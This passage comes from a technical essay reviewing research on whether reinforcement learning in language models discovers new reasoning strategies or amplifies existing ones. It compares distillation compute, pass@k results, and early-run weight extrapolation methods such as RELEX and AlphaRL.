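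The lab estimates that training on 2 million prompts would take about as much compute as the 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning that brought Qwen's 8B model to 67.6%. This estimate is rough and may be too high. The student's extra training takes $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, which H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would finish in about 1,050 GPU hours. The training comes much closer to reinforcement learning in GPU hours if the developer also has to generate the texts, which takes another $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs and uses the hardware less efficiently.

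On-policy distillation raised the same 60% student to 70% in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts with four rollouts each. Thinking Machines Lab puts the saving over off-policy distillation at 9 to 30 times, depending on how it counts the teacher's compute:

| What the comparison counts | Off-policy FLOPs | On-policy FLOPs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's scoring, but not its writing of the texts | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ | 9 times |
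| Student's compute only | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{19}$ | 18 times |
| All teacher and student compute | $4.9 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ | 30 times |

The 9-fold figure applies when the texts already exist, as they did here, or when many student models are trained on them. The lab estimates the saving in GPU hours at about 18-fold, because scoring finished text parallelises well. The 30-fold figure applies to a new task for which the teacher must first generate the dataset.

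All three figures cover only the last ten points. Both methods start from the student already trained on 400,000 prompts, and that training took more than twice the compute of the on-policy stage. Including the earlier training reduces the saving to between 3.4 and 4.4 times.

A teacher supplies the reasoning strategies in both off-policy and on-policy distillation, yet the off-policy method takes at least nine times as much compute for the same gain. The compute needed for distillation is therefore a poor guide to how much the original reinforcement learning run used for discovery. By the lab's estimate, comparing that run with off-policy distillation would suggest that discovery took almost none of its compute, while comparing it with on-policy distillation would suggest nearly all. The comparison between the two methods is weakened because the off-policy result at 70% is an extrapolation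 and the teachers differed, with Qwen3-8B doing the on-policy scoring.

### What the student must already be able to do

On-policy distillation works best when the student sometimes does what the teacher would do, which is partly why Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tuned its student on finished texts.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* gives two examples of transfer failing. A student trained with reverse KL followed its teacher's step-by-step format perfectly but filled in wrong numbers, such as 0135 instead of 8135. Training with forward KL and the same teacher produced the right numbers. Another student, trained with forward KL, recalled every fact but worked through a branching calculation from left to right, because its teacher had never learned to handle branches. Training with reverse KL and a teacher that could handle branches corrected the order.

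A large gap between teacher and student can also make the student worse. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko, Abdali and colleagues, 2026) started with a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that averaged 44.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. On-policy distillation from Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, a model from another family that averages 64.5%, lowered the student's average to 35.1%. Using Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as the teacher instead, which shares the student's Qwen ancestry, raised the average from 44.4% to 54.4%.

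Ko and colleagues trace much of the problem to a few extreme scores. Most scores are near zero, but a token with a probability of 0.3 from the student and 0.0001 from the teacher gets a score of −8. In the mathematics runs, the most negative 1% of scores accounted for about 96% of the estimated squared gradient. Within ten steps, the student's average probability per token for its own original reasoning had fallen to about 40% of its starting value. Limiting the negative scores and later training only on tokens where the student was uncertain raised the result with the Phi teacher to 47.0%. The same student could therefore learn something from the same teacher, so the update rule caused part of the failure.

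A teacher's accuracy does not reliably predict how much it will improve a student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares four teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the most accurate, a 4-billion-weight model trained with GRPO, improved the student least. The paper attributes this to differences in how well the teachers' scores separate the student's correct rollouts from its incorrect ones.

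That separation can be weak even when the teacher can solve the problem. *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines problems that Qwen3-32B solved in all four attempts. The student, Qwen3-8B, got 87% of its own attempts right, but 15% of all its tokens were tokens in failed attempts that the teacher agreed with. Some of this agreement is harmless, because a failed solution can contain many correct steps.

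Thinking Machines Lab gives an example of useful scoring. A student model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic, and the teacher penalised the words that began this mistake. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from those words. If a teacher fails to penalise those few words, it helps the student little, even if it scores many other tokens.

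### Training on the student's own text

*RL Starts before RL* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of who writes the training text. The student had 8 billion weights and the teacher had 32 billion. Both were Qwen3-VL models, which handle images as well as text. In four of the runs, the student learned from the teacher's full probability distribution at every position.

| Training | Average on 20 benchmarks |
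|---|---|
| None | 58.8 |
| Student's text, reverse KL | 60.7 |
| Student's text, forward KL | 60.2 |
| Teacher's text, reverse KL | 57.1 |
| Teacher's text, forward KL | 56.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 52.9 |

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, training on the student's own text improved the student, while training on the teacher's text made it worse, even though the teacher's feedback was equally dense in both cases. This conflicts with Piskorz and colleagues' finding that forward KL works well with text from either model. One possible reason is that Dong and colleagues' student was already capable, and training on the teacher's text made it lose useful habits.

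When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers sampled from the model itself, the model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate, even though in principle it had nothing to learn from those answers. The lab suggests that any finite sample differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model a little. After that, the model is training on text it would no longer write in quite the same way.

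Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that small student models, with up to 3 billion weights, did not consistently benefit from long reasoning or larger teachers. Mixing long and short examples, or texts from larger and smaller teachers, worked better than using either kind alone.

### How 920 texts outperformed reinforcement learning

Off-policy distillation can still take very little compute when the student is large enough. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 answer each one once. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B for five passes on all of these answers, including the 15% that were wrong. They compared the resulting model with three public models that other teams had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning alone.

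| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B base | – | 16.8% | 46.9% |
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2% | 82.7% |
| DAPO-32B | 17,000 | 50.6% | 71.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 57,000 | 41.9% | 65.9% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-32B | 8,000 | 27.3% | 48.7% |

Hu and colleagues say the fine-tuning takes under three hours on 16 GPUs, or less than 48 GPU hours. They say reinforcement learning on a model of this size typically takes more than 64 GPUs for more than 48 hours, or over 3,000 GPU hours. Neither figure includes training R1.

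DeepSeek's distilled model, which had the same base and teacher but 800,000 texts, scored 72.6%. The two teams' evaluation settings may differ, but this suggests that the first 920 texts added 44 points and that almost 900 times as many added only 11 more. The student seems to adopt R1's general way of reasoning almost immediately, then needs far more text to use it reliably or to learn more mathematics. If so, transfer has a slow phase, like amplification in reinforcement learning.

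Hu and colleagues attribute the result to two behaviors, trying another approach and noticing that the current one may be wrong. They used GPT-4o to label the answers and counted nearly eight instances of each behavior per answer from the distilled model on AIME 2024. The reinforcement-trained models showed both much less often, only slightly more than the base model. Longer answers leave more room for both behaviors, and the distilled model's answers averaged about 14,000 tokens, compared with 7,900 for DAPO-32B.

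One experiment tested whether the student had learned only R1's vocabulary by preventing it from writing words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". Its accuracy fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, but it had learned more than a set of phrases, because it still changed approach and questioned its work, sometimes by switching to Chinese.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can miss a useful strategy that a teacher can pass on with little compute. It supports the idea that discovery is hard for models of this size. But we can't tell from it how much of the three runs' compute went to discovering these habits, because the habits never became common in those runs.

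### Accuracy and the range of solvable problems

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR raised the pass@1 of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model by more than 12 points on 500 test problems. Its pass@256 barely changed, going from 97.2% to 97.0%.

The gains came mostly on problems that the base model already solved fairly often. Of the 18 problems that the base model solved one to four times in 256 attempts, the trained model never solved three. Kim and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's groups of attempts, which usually contain no success on such problems, so easier problems determine how the weights change.

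Fine-tuning the base model on up to eight of its own correct answers per training problem raised test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on correct answers from the RL-trained model raised accuracy to 74.2%, almost matching that model's 74.8%. As in the back-distillation experiment, the transfer worked almost completely, this time with off-policy data.

Kim and colleagues' result shows that one round of selecting correct answers cannot replace RLVR. They conclude that reinforcement learning had produced good answers that the base model could not write, but the base model may have written them rarely. If such answers made up 1% of its correct answers, a selection of eight would usually include none of them, while the RL-trained model might write them most of the time.

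Yue and colleagues had found that distillation, unlike RLVR, could widen the range of problems a model can solve. To find out why, Kim and colleagues compared two distilled versions of the 1.5-billion-weight model. DeepSeek's version, trained on 800,000 R1 texts, reached a pass@256 of 70.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 56.7% for the base model. They trained the other version only on QwQ-32B's answers to problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. Its accuracy on the 500 test problems rose from 60% to 68%, but its range did not widen, and it now failed every attempt at 7 of those 18 hard problems.

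They conclude that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge, and that distilling reasoning habits alone has much the same effect as RLVR. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the filter removed only the roughly 3% of training problems that the base model had never solved. DeepSeek's dataset was also at least 25 times larger and came from a different teacher, and either difference could have widened the range.

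### What the teacher passes on

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* that teachers did not help most on problems they could solve themselves, although they should have if they mainly passed on ways to solve particular problems. For each of two students, they used two alternative teachers, one with additional reinforcement learning and a larger one trained by the same recipe as the student. For each pair of teachers, they built one set of 7,000 problems that both teachers had answered correctly and another that both had answered wrongly.

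| Student | Teacher | Gain when teachers were right | Gain when teachers were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B (additional RL) | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B (same recipe) | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math (additional RL) | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B (same recipe) | +0.2 | +1.2 |

The gains are in percentage points, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The teachers with additional reinforcement learning helped even on problems they had got wrong, while the larger teachers barely helped even on problems they had solved. Yang and colleagues tested each teacher only once per problem, so some of the "wrong" problems were probably ones the teachers could solve on another attempt, but the teachers' correctness still made little difference.

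One proposed explanation concerns where a model is uncertain. The entropy of its next-token probabilities measures this uncertainty at each position. It is high when several continuations seem plausible and low when one dominates. The sequence of these values is the text's entropy shape. In successful runs, the student's entropy shape moved closer to the teacher's as accuracy improved. In failed runs, the two shapes were already similar at the start, so the student had little to learn about where to keep several continuations plausible.

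Yang and colleagues tested this by building artificial teachers. At each position, they kept one model's ranking of the possible tokens but adjusted the probabilities to match another model's entropy. For example, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 might become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, which keeps the order but raises the entropy.

An artificial teacher for the R1-Distill-1.5B student combined the student's own rankings with JustRL's entropies. An exact copy of the student would have taught it nothing, so any gain had to come from JustRL's entropies. This teacher raised accuracy by 2.2 points after 100 steps, compared with 4.8 for the real JustRL. In the opposite test, the successful teachers kept most, but not all, of their effect when given an unsuccessful model's entropies. Both the choice of tokens and the level of confidence therefore matter.

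JustRL is the R1-Distill-1.5B student after further reinforcement learning, so this is another case of distilling a model back into its starting point. Nearly half of the gain required no change in the student's top-ranked token at each position. This suggests that much of what reinforcement learning changed was the probability of choices the model could already make, which fits amplification better than discovery. The result doesn't rule out discovery, because making the second-ranked token more likely at several points in a row can produce a line of reasoning that the student almost never completed before.

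On this account, the teacher passes on a general habit of when to commit and when to consider alternatives, rather than a method for each type of problem. That would also explain how Thinking Machines Lab transferred most of a teacher's ability using a single limit problem.

The results also suggest that a good teacher must differ from the student in some useful way. Yang and colleagues report that *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) had already shown that a teacher with additional training can help more than a stronger teacher trained with the student's own recipe. Among Yang and colleagues' ten student–teacher pairs, gains were larger when the entropy shapes were initially less alike. But all ten teachers were closely related to their students, and the damage from the Phi teacher suggests that a greater difference is not always better. They tested only mathematics,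 with students of fewer than 2 billion weights.

### Distillation as preparation for reinforcement learning

A transfer can also be useful when it barely changes the student's accuracy. In text-only experiments, Dong and colleagues prepared Qwen3-8B in different ways, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, then trained each version with reinforcement learning under the same settings.

| Preparation | Average before RL | Average after RL |
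|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 |

On-policy distillation alone added only half a point, but after reinforcement learning the student scored 7.3 points higher than the one with no preparation. Fine-tuning gave the best average before reinforcement learning and the worst after it. Initial pass@k would not have predicted the 7.3-point gap either, because pass@64 on 1,024 training problems was 80.0% after on-policy distillation and 80.4% with no preparation.

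Dong and colleagues suggest that on-policy distillation brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's while leaving alternatives for reinforcement learning to test. On words associated with reasoning, such as those that introduce a new step, the student's average entropy was 1.05 after on-policy distillation and 0.97 with no preparation, but only 0.24 after fine-tuning. They did not separate the effect of the higher entropy from the effect of closer agreement with the teacher.

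These results cast some doubt on the idea that distillation transfers a finished strategy. Distillation made the student's later reinforcement learning more effective, but most of the improvement came during that later training, which still had to amplify what the student had received. The experiment doesn't show that distilling first saves compute overall, because Dong and colleagues did not compare total compute. They also stopped each run when it became unstable, so the final averages may partly reflect how long each version could keep training.

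The best form of distillation also depends on whether reinforcement learning follows. In the experiments with images, reverse KL on the student's text averaged 60.7 before reinforcement learning, compared with 60.2 for forward KL. Afterwards, forward KL averaged 64.9 to reverse KL's 63.0, although both versions had started with the same pass@64 of 92.7%.

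## Evidence that strategies are already present or found early

The small amount of compute needed to transfer strategies is weak evidence of how long the teacher's own run took to find them. Researchers have examined such runs more directly by sampling the base model hundreds of times to see what it can already do, and by checking how early in a run its final result becomes predictable.

### Correct answers in the base model's samples

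Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 32B. The RL-trained models had higher pass@1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, a 32B base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at pass@128. Tests on coding and on problems with images showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already received some fine-tuning.

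In a smaller experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with eight rollouts per problem. Pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The model became much more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, with pass@1 still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

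Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked with a success rate below 5%. On AIME 2024, they found sound solutions for five of six such problems, excluding one unclear case. The base model also solved almost all the AIME problems that the RL-trained model solved.

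These results put a rough limit on the compute needed for discovery. If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, RLVR needs 256 rollouts on average to get its first success, or 16 visits to the problem with 16 rollouts each. A strategy that appears at the same rate on every problem would turn up about four times in a single step of 1,024 rollouts, so a run of several hundred steps must spend nearly all its compute on something other than discovering it.

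DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, by contrast, scored well above its base model however many attempts the models were given. Yue and colleagues attribute this advantage to new reasoning patterns learned from the teacher, but Kim and colleagues' comparison suggests that new knowledge may explain part of it.

### Objections to reading pass@k as a limit

Pass@k doesn't distinguish between strategies that reach the same correct answer. A base model might solve a problem by trying cases while the trained model uses a general argument, and both would count equally. To check whether the reasoning itself was already present, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. The trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as its own most typical answers. But they measured this on only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model.

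Perplexity is also a poor way to detect rare strategies because it averages over all the tokens in a text. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on five unusual choices, each with a probability of 1% under the base model. Together, these choices make the solution ten billion times less likely than if the model always made them, but they raise its perplexity by only about 2%.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object to using a fall in pass@256 as evidence that training found nothing new. RLVR mostly updates the model on problems it already solves sometimes. If a problem's true success rate is 1 in 8, its pass@256 is already practically 100%, so further training on it can't raise that score. The same training can still make the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems, so the overall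 figure can fall even when training has produced new successes.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their setup gives each wrong answer a reward of −1, so eight failures still make the model less likely to produce those responses again, whereas the same group would provide no learning signal under GRPO.

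Their argument is too strong because it treats one observed success as proof that a problem is already solved. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 0.8% chance of producing a success in eight rollouts, but its pass@256 is only 23%. Updates after that success could therefore raise pass@256 a great deal. These rare first successes are also the most important ones for discovery.

To see what training adds or removes, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) counted distinct solutions in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*. They sampled 256 answers per problem from several models and grouped answers with similar text. The table gives the average number of groups per AIME 2024 problem for models with 1.5 billion weights.

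| Model | Distinct correct solutions | Distinct incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 | 88.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 |
| After distillation | 22.2 | 82.2 |
| After distillation, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 |

Reinforcement learning mainly removed wrong solutions, while distillation added correct ones. In most of the other comparisons by Matsutani and colleagues, reinforcement learning also reduced the number of distinct correct solutions. But they grouped solutions by overlapping strings of characters, so two groups may contain the same strategy in different words. Distilled models also write longer answers, which alone may produce more groups.

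These objections show that a fall in pass@k is weak evidence against discovery, and that a base model can answer correctly without using the strategy that training later favours. None of them shows that discovery takes a lot of compute. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), also cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which RL-trained models produced solutions that the base model never did.

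### How few tokens reinforcement learning changes

Akgül and colleagues looked for the effect of reinforcement learning in individual tokens. They had a base model answer the 500 test problems of MATH-500 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. At every position, they checked which token the RL-trained version would have ranked as most probable after the same text.

Across four pairs of Qwen models, the trained model preferred a different token from the base model at 1% to 4% of positions. The token it preferred there was nearly always among the base model's top five, and on average was about the second most likely. It fell outside the top five at between 0.01% and 0.12% of positions, although the paper's text gives the number as zero. The base model was also less certain where the two disagreed, with an entropy about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

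Akgül and colleagues then had the base model generate text and inserted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, while random replacements at the same positions gave no improvement. They treat the match as causal evidence, but the procedure almost guarantees it. Replacing every token on which the models disagree produces the same text that the trained model would have generated with greedy decoding, except at the few positions outside the top five.

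A more informative version of the test inserted the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy exceeded a threshold, which left some disagreements in place. This changed 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens, and it matched the trained model on one pair, came close on another and substantially improved the base model on the other two. The choices that matter therefore seem to fall mostly where the base model is uncertain.

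A strategy can be hard to find even if training changes few tokens. If 2% of positions change, a 1,000-token solution contains 20 changes. If the base model gave each of those tokens a probability of 30%, it would make all 20 choices in about 3 of every 100 billion attempts. The strategy may be far more common than that, because many other texts could carry it out. The token counts are therefore consistent with a strategy that the base model uses often and with one it almost never completes.

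Akgül and colleagues also distilled each trained model into a small adapter for its base model, using texts for only 100 problems. The adapters had less than 0.5% as many weights as the trained models and matched their accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K. Like the back-distillation test, this result doesn't show how much of the original run's compute went to discovery.

### Training once on the base model's own attempts

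A more direct test is to leave out the teacher and most of the sampling. Akgül and colleagues do this with a method called ReasonMaxxer:

1. The base model answers 150 mathematics problems 20 times each, which gives 3,000 rollouts, and a program checks the answers.
2. The developer keeps 50 problems that have both correct and incorrect answers, which leaves 1,000 rollouts.
3. The base model's entropy marks the most uncertain few percent of positions as decision points.
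4. A small LoRA adapter trains on these rollouts once, and no new rollouts follow.

The training loss for a rollout with advantage $A_i$ is

$$-\sum_{t \in D} A_i \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{t \notin D} \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of decision points. At those positions, training makes tokens from correct rollouts more likely and tokens from incorrect ones less likely. Everywhere else, the KL term keeps the model close to the base model, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The advantages are the same as in GRPO.

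The table compares ReasonMaxxer with two sets of public RL-trained models. Scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with the training cost in brackets.

| Base model | Before training | SimpleRL-Zoo | Open-Reasoner-Zero | ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.7% ($200) | 24.6% ($1,200) | 28.2% ($4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 41.0% ($600) | 48.5% ($6,300) | 47.2% ($5) |
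| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 40.9% ($5,737) | 43.6% ($103,000) | 44.0% ($25) |

Akgül and colleagues claim that their method cuts costs about a thousandfold. In this table, it costs 300 to 4,100 times less than Open-Reasoner-Zero and 50 to 230 times less than SimpleRL-Zoo. They measured their own costs but estimated many of the others from published training scripts and rental prices.

The accuracy comparison needs more caution. They report 6.7% on AIME 2024 for both of the 32B models trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 27.3% and 41.9% in the tests by Hu, Lu and colleagues. ReasonMaxxer's 32B model scored 11.7%, less than the untrained base model scored in those earlier tests. Differences in prompts or answer length could explain these gaps. If the test conditions lowered the RL-trained models' scores more than ReasonMaxxer's, the two approaches may look more equal than they are.

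ReasonMaxxer also keeps much of what reinforcement learning does. It samples answers, grades them and uses the difference between successes and failures, but it does not use the improved model to generate new rollouts for the next update. Its 3,000 rollouts would fill fewer than three steps of the running example. It also discards every problem that the base model failed 20 times out of 20, so it can only learn from methods that already work fairly often.

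If the scores hold up, they are strong evidence that the compared runs needed little discovery to reach this accuracy. They also suggest that amplification can take far less compute than it normally does. Part of the improvement comes from training on incorrect rollouts as well as correct ones. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, training only on correct rollouts raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 29.8% to 39.8%, while training on both raised it to 50.2%.

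### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

Sampling the base model shows what was available at the start. To find out when a run learned what it needed, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, tried to predict the final weights from the early ones. They trained three Qwen models on MATH with GRPO for 500 steps, by which time accuracy had levelled off, and saved the weights after every step. Their method, RELEX, treats each weight matrix separately:

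1. Take the saved versions from the first 75 or 100 steps and subtract the base model's matrix from each. This gives the total change up to each step.
2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of data, to find the single direction $v$ that best describes all these changes.
3. Measure how far the matrix had moved along $v$ at each step, and fit a straight line $c(t) = at + b$ to those distances.
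4. Extend the line to a later step $T$ and calculate the predicted matrix as

$$\hat{W}_T = W_0 + (aT + b)\,v$$

where $W_0$ is the base model's matrix. For example, if a matrix moves 0.01 units along $v$ per step and the line starts at zero, it will have moved 0.75 units by step 75, and RELEX predicts 5 units at step 500. The calculation needs no further rollouts or weight updates.

| Model | Base accuracy on MATH | Full run of 500 steps | RELEX | Steps observed |
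|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 75 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 75 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 100 |

The results were similar when Wei and colleagues added five sets of competition problems that the models had not trained on. On average across all six benchmarks, RELEX scored 1.6 points higher than full training for the smallest model, 0.7 points higher for the 4B model and 0.9 points lower for the 8B model.

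This bears on discovery because a line fitted to the first 75 steps contains no information from later ones. If the run had found an important new strategy at step 300, the weights would probably have had to move in a new direction, and the prediction would have missed the gain. The models apparently had what they needed for the MATH test by step 75 or 100, and the later steps mostly moved the weights further in the same direction.

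The steady pace is a further, weaker sign that the useful behaviour was common from the start. A rare strategy, like the one in the earlier two-strategy example, would spread faster as it became more common, so a line fitted to the early steps would fall far short of the later ones. However, an optimiser such as Adam could hide this acceleration.

Wei and colleagues tried four windows, and the 75-step window gave the best result at step 500 for the two smaller models. With the 4B model, 50 steps gave 84.1% and 125 steps gave 83.7%, so observing more of the run made the prediction worse. They acknowledge that a developer would have to test to find the right window for each model. Even the worst windows came within 4 points of full training at step 500.

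Much longer predictions often failed. With a 50-step window, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 84.7% at predicted step 500 to 22.7% at step 1,000, and both smaller models also got worse. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which claims continued improvement when RELEX extrapolates from 50 steps to 1,000.

### How much of the improvement came early

When Wei and colleagues extended the 75-step observation window by only 25 steps, the models RELEX predicted scored 67.8%, 79.6% and 83.7% on MATH, in order of size. These models achieved 84%, 73% and 67% of the full run's improvement. Most of the gain came within about the first fifth of training, which makes RELEX less impressive because further extrapolation could add only a few points.

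Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, report actual accuracies partway through training. Their method, AlphaRL, also relies on a single main direction per matrix. It recomputes this direction at each checkpoint and fits a linear relation between the direction's changes and the model's accuracy on MATH-500. It then uses that relation to calculate the update that should give the final accuracy. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base trained with GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and RLOO.

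| Benchmark and algorithm | 10% of training | 10% plus AlphaRL | 40% of training | 40% plus AlphaRL | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, DAPO | 70.3% | 76.5% | 77.6% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 64.7% | 67.6% | 72.3% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| MATH-500, RLOO | 57.3% | 60.5% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 12.5% | 15.0% | 15.8% | 28.3% | 28.5% |
| AIME 2024, GRPO | 9.2% | 12.5% | 15.8% | 22.3% | 26.4% |
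| AIME 2024, RLOO | 11.7% | 11.7% | 16.7% | 17.9% | 27.5% |

On MATH-500, the models were within about 6 points of their final accuracy after 40% of training. On the harder AIME problems, they had reached only 55% to 61% of their final scores by then, and much of the improvement came later. AlphaRL predicted nearly all of that late improvement from the first 40% of steps with DAPO, but almost none with RLOO. None of its predictions from the first 10% of steps came close on AIME.

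The late gains on AIME therefore don't all have the same explanation. In the DAPO run, the model mostly moved further in a direction it had already found. The RLOO run may have found something new after the 40% mark, or its weights may have followed a less regular path. AlphaRL also uses information that a developer wouldn't have in practice. Cai and colleagues express accuracy relative to the fully trained model, so the target requires the result of the run that the method is supposed to replace.

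Cai and colleagues found that the single direction recovered about 99% of the reasoning performance of RL-trained models on average. It did not work for models trained with supervised fine-tuning or distillation, which changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as RL did. The single direction also worked slightly less well early in RL than later, which they attribute to updates that did not yet point in a consistent direction. Either a short search for strategies at the start of training or noisy updates toward a strategy the model already had could produce this pattern.

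### Whether 500 steps on MATH resemble a long run

MATH offers little opportunity to discover new strategies, because the three base models in the RELEX experiments already answered 48% to 74% of its test problems correctly on the first try. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on a broader set of problems, for about 20 times as many steps as a 500-step RELEX run. A straight line through the first 75 steps of such a run is therefore weak evidence that R1-Zero's path was straight for thousands of steps.

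The RELEX runs also continued until accuracy stopped rising, and such runs can waste much of their compute. Chen and colleagues trained on MATH for 20 passes over the data and saw almost no benefit after the fifth. From then on, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on unseen MATH problems stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64% of the training weight was on problems that the model got right at least seven times out of eight.

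Three quarters of that run therefore made the model more reliable on problems it had trained on, with little benefit elsewhere. This was amplification, but a developer could have skipped most of it. Similarly, some of the saving claimed for extrapolation may come from comparing it with runs that were longer than necessary.

Thinking Machines Lab's 70-step run started from Qwen3-8B-Base, one of the models that Wei and colleagues used. The two teams used different data and settings, but the run may have fallen entirely within the early period when accuracy rises fastest. If so, skipping late, predictable steps would explain little of the compute that distillation saved.

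In runs like those in the RELEX experiments, developers now spend a lot of compute on the later part of amplification, but they could instead stop at step 75 or 100 and calculate the rest, at least after finding a suitable window. Wei and colleagues tested only GRPO, mathematics and Qwen models, so whether this shortcut works for coding or for other model families is an open question.

### Evidence that strategies change later in training

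*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides training into an early stage that improves execution and a later stage that improves strategy. It classifies each token in a solution as planning or execution. Planning tokens belong to phrases that steer the solution, such as those that propose another approach or return to the problem's conditions. All other tokens, including those in calculations and substitutions, count as execution.

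The paper identified planning phrases automatically by collecting phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouping those with similar meanings, and keeping the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. It then tracked both kinds of token during the training of eight models, some of which also handle images.

Early in training, the models quickly became more certain about execution tokens, but this soon levelled off. The variety of planning phrases rose over a much longer period, together with accuracy and answer length. Variety rose steadily in Qwen models, but only after a delay in Llama. The early stage was short or absent in stronger models. Wang and colleagues conclude that once a model can carry out its steps reliably, exploring and mastering strategies drives further progress.

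The result from Wang and colleagues seems to support the view that discovery takes up much of a run, but their entropy measure can't distinguish discovery from amplification. Entropy rises when a model uses the planning phrases on their list more evenly. A model that uses one phrase 99% of the time and another 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits. If it later uses both equally, the entropy is 1 bit, although no new phrase has appeared. The list is also poorly suited to detecting the first use of a rare phrase, since it includes only phrases that are common across many solutions. Wang and colleagues themselves describe reinforcement learning as rediscovering a layer of strategy that the model inherited from pretraining.

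They also found that training with extra weight on planning tokens works better than standard GRPO. This suggests that part of the later stage's compute goes to credit assignment, because GRPO spreads each reward over thousands of execution tokens that no longer need much improvement.

The two stages do not always occur in the same order. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the model learned which method to use long before it finished getting better at carrying it out. But choosing between two familiar methods is much simpler than learning when to plan, check and backtrack in competition mathematics.

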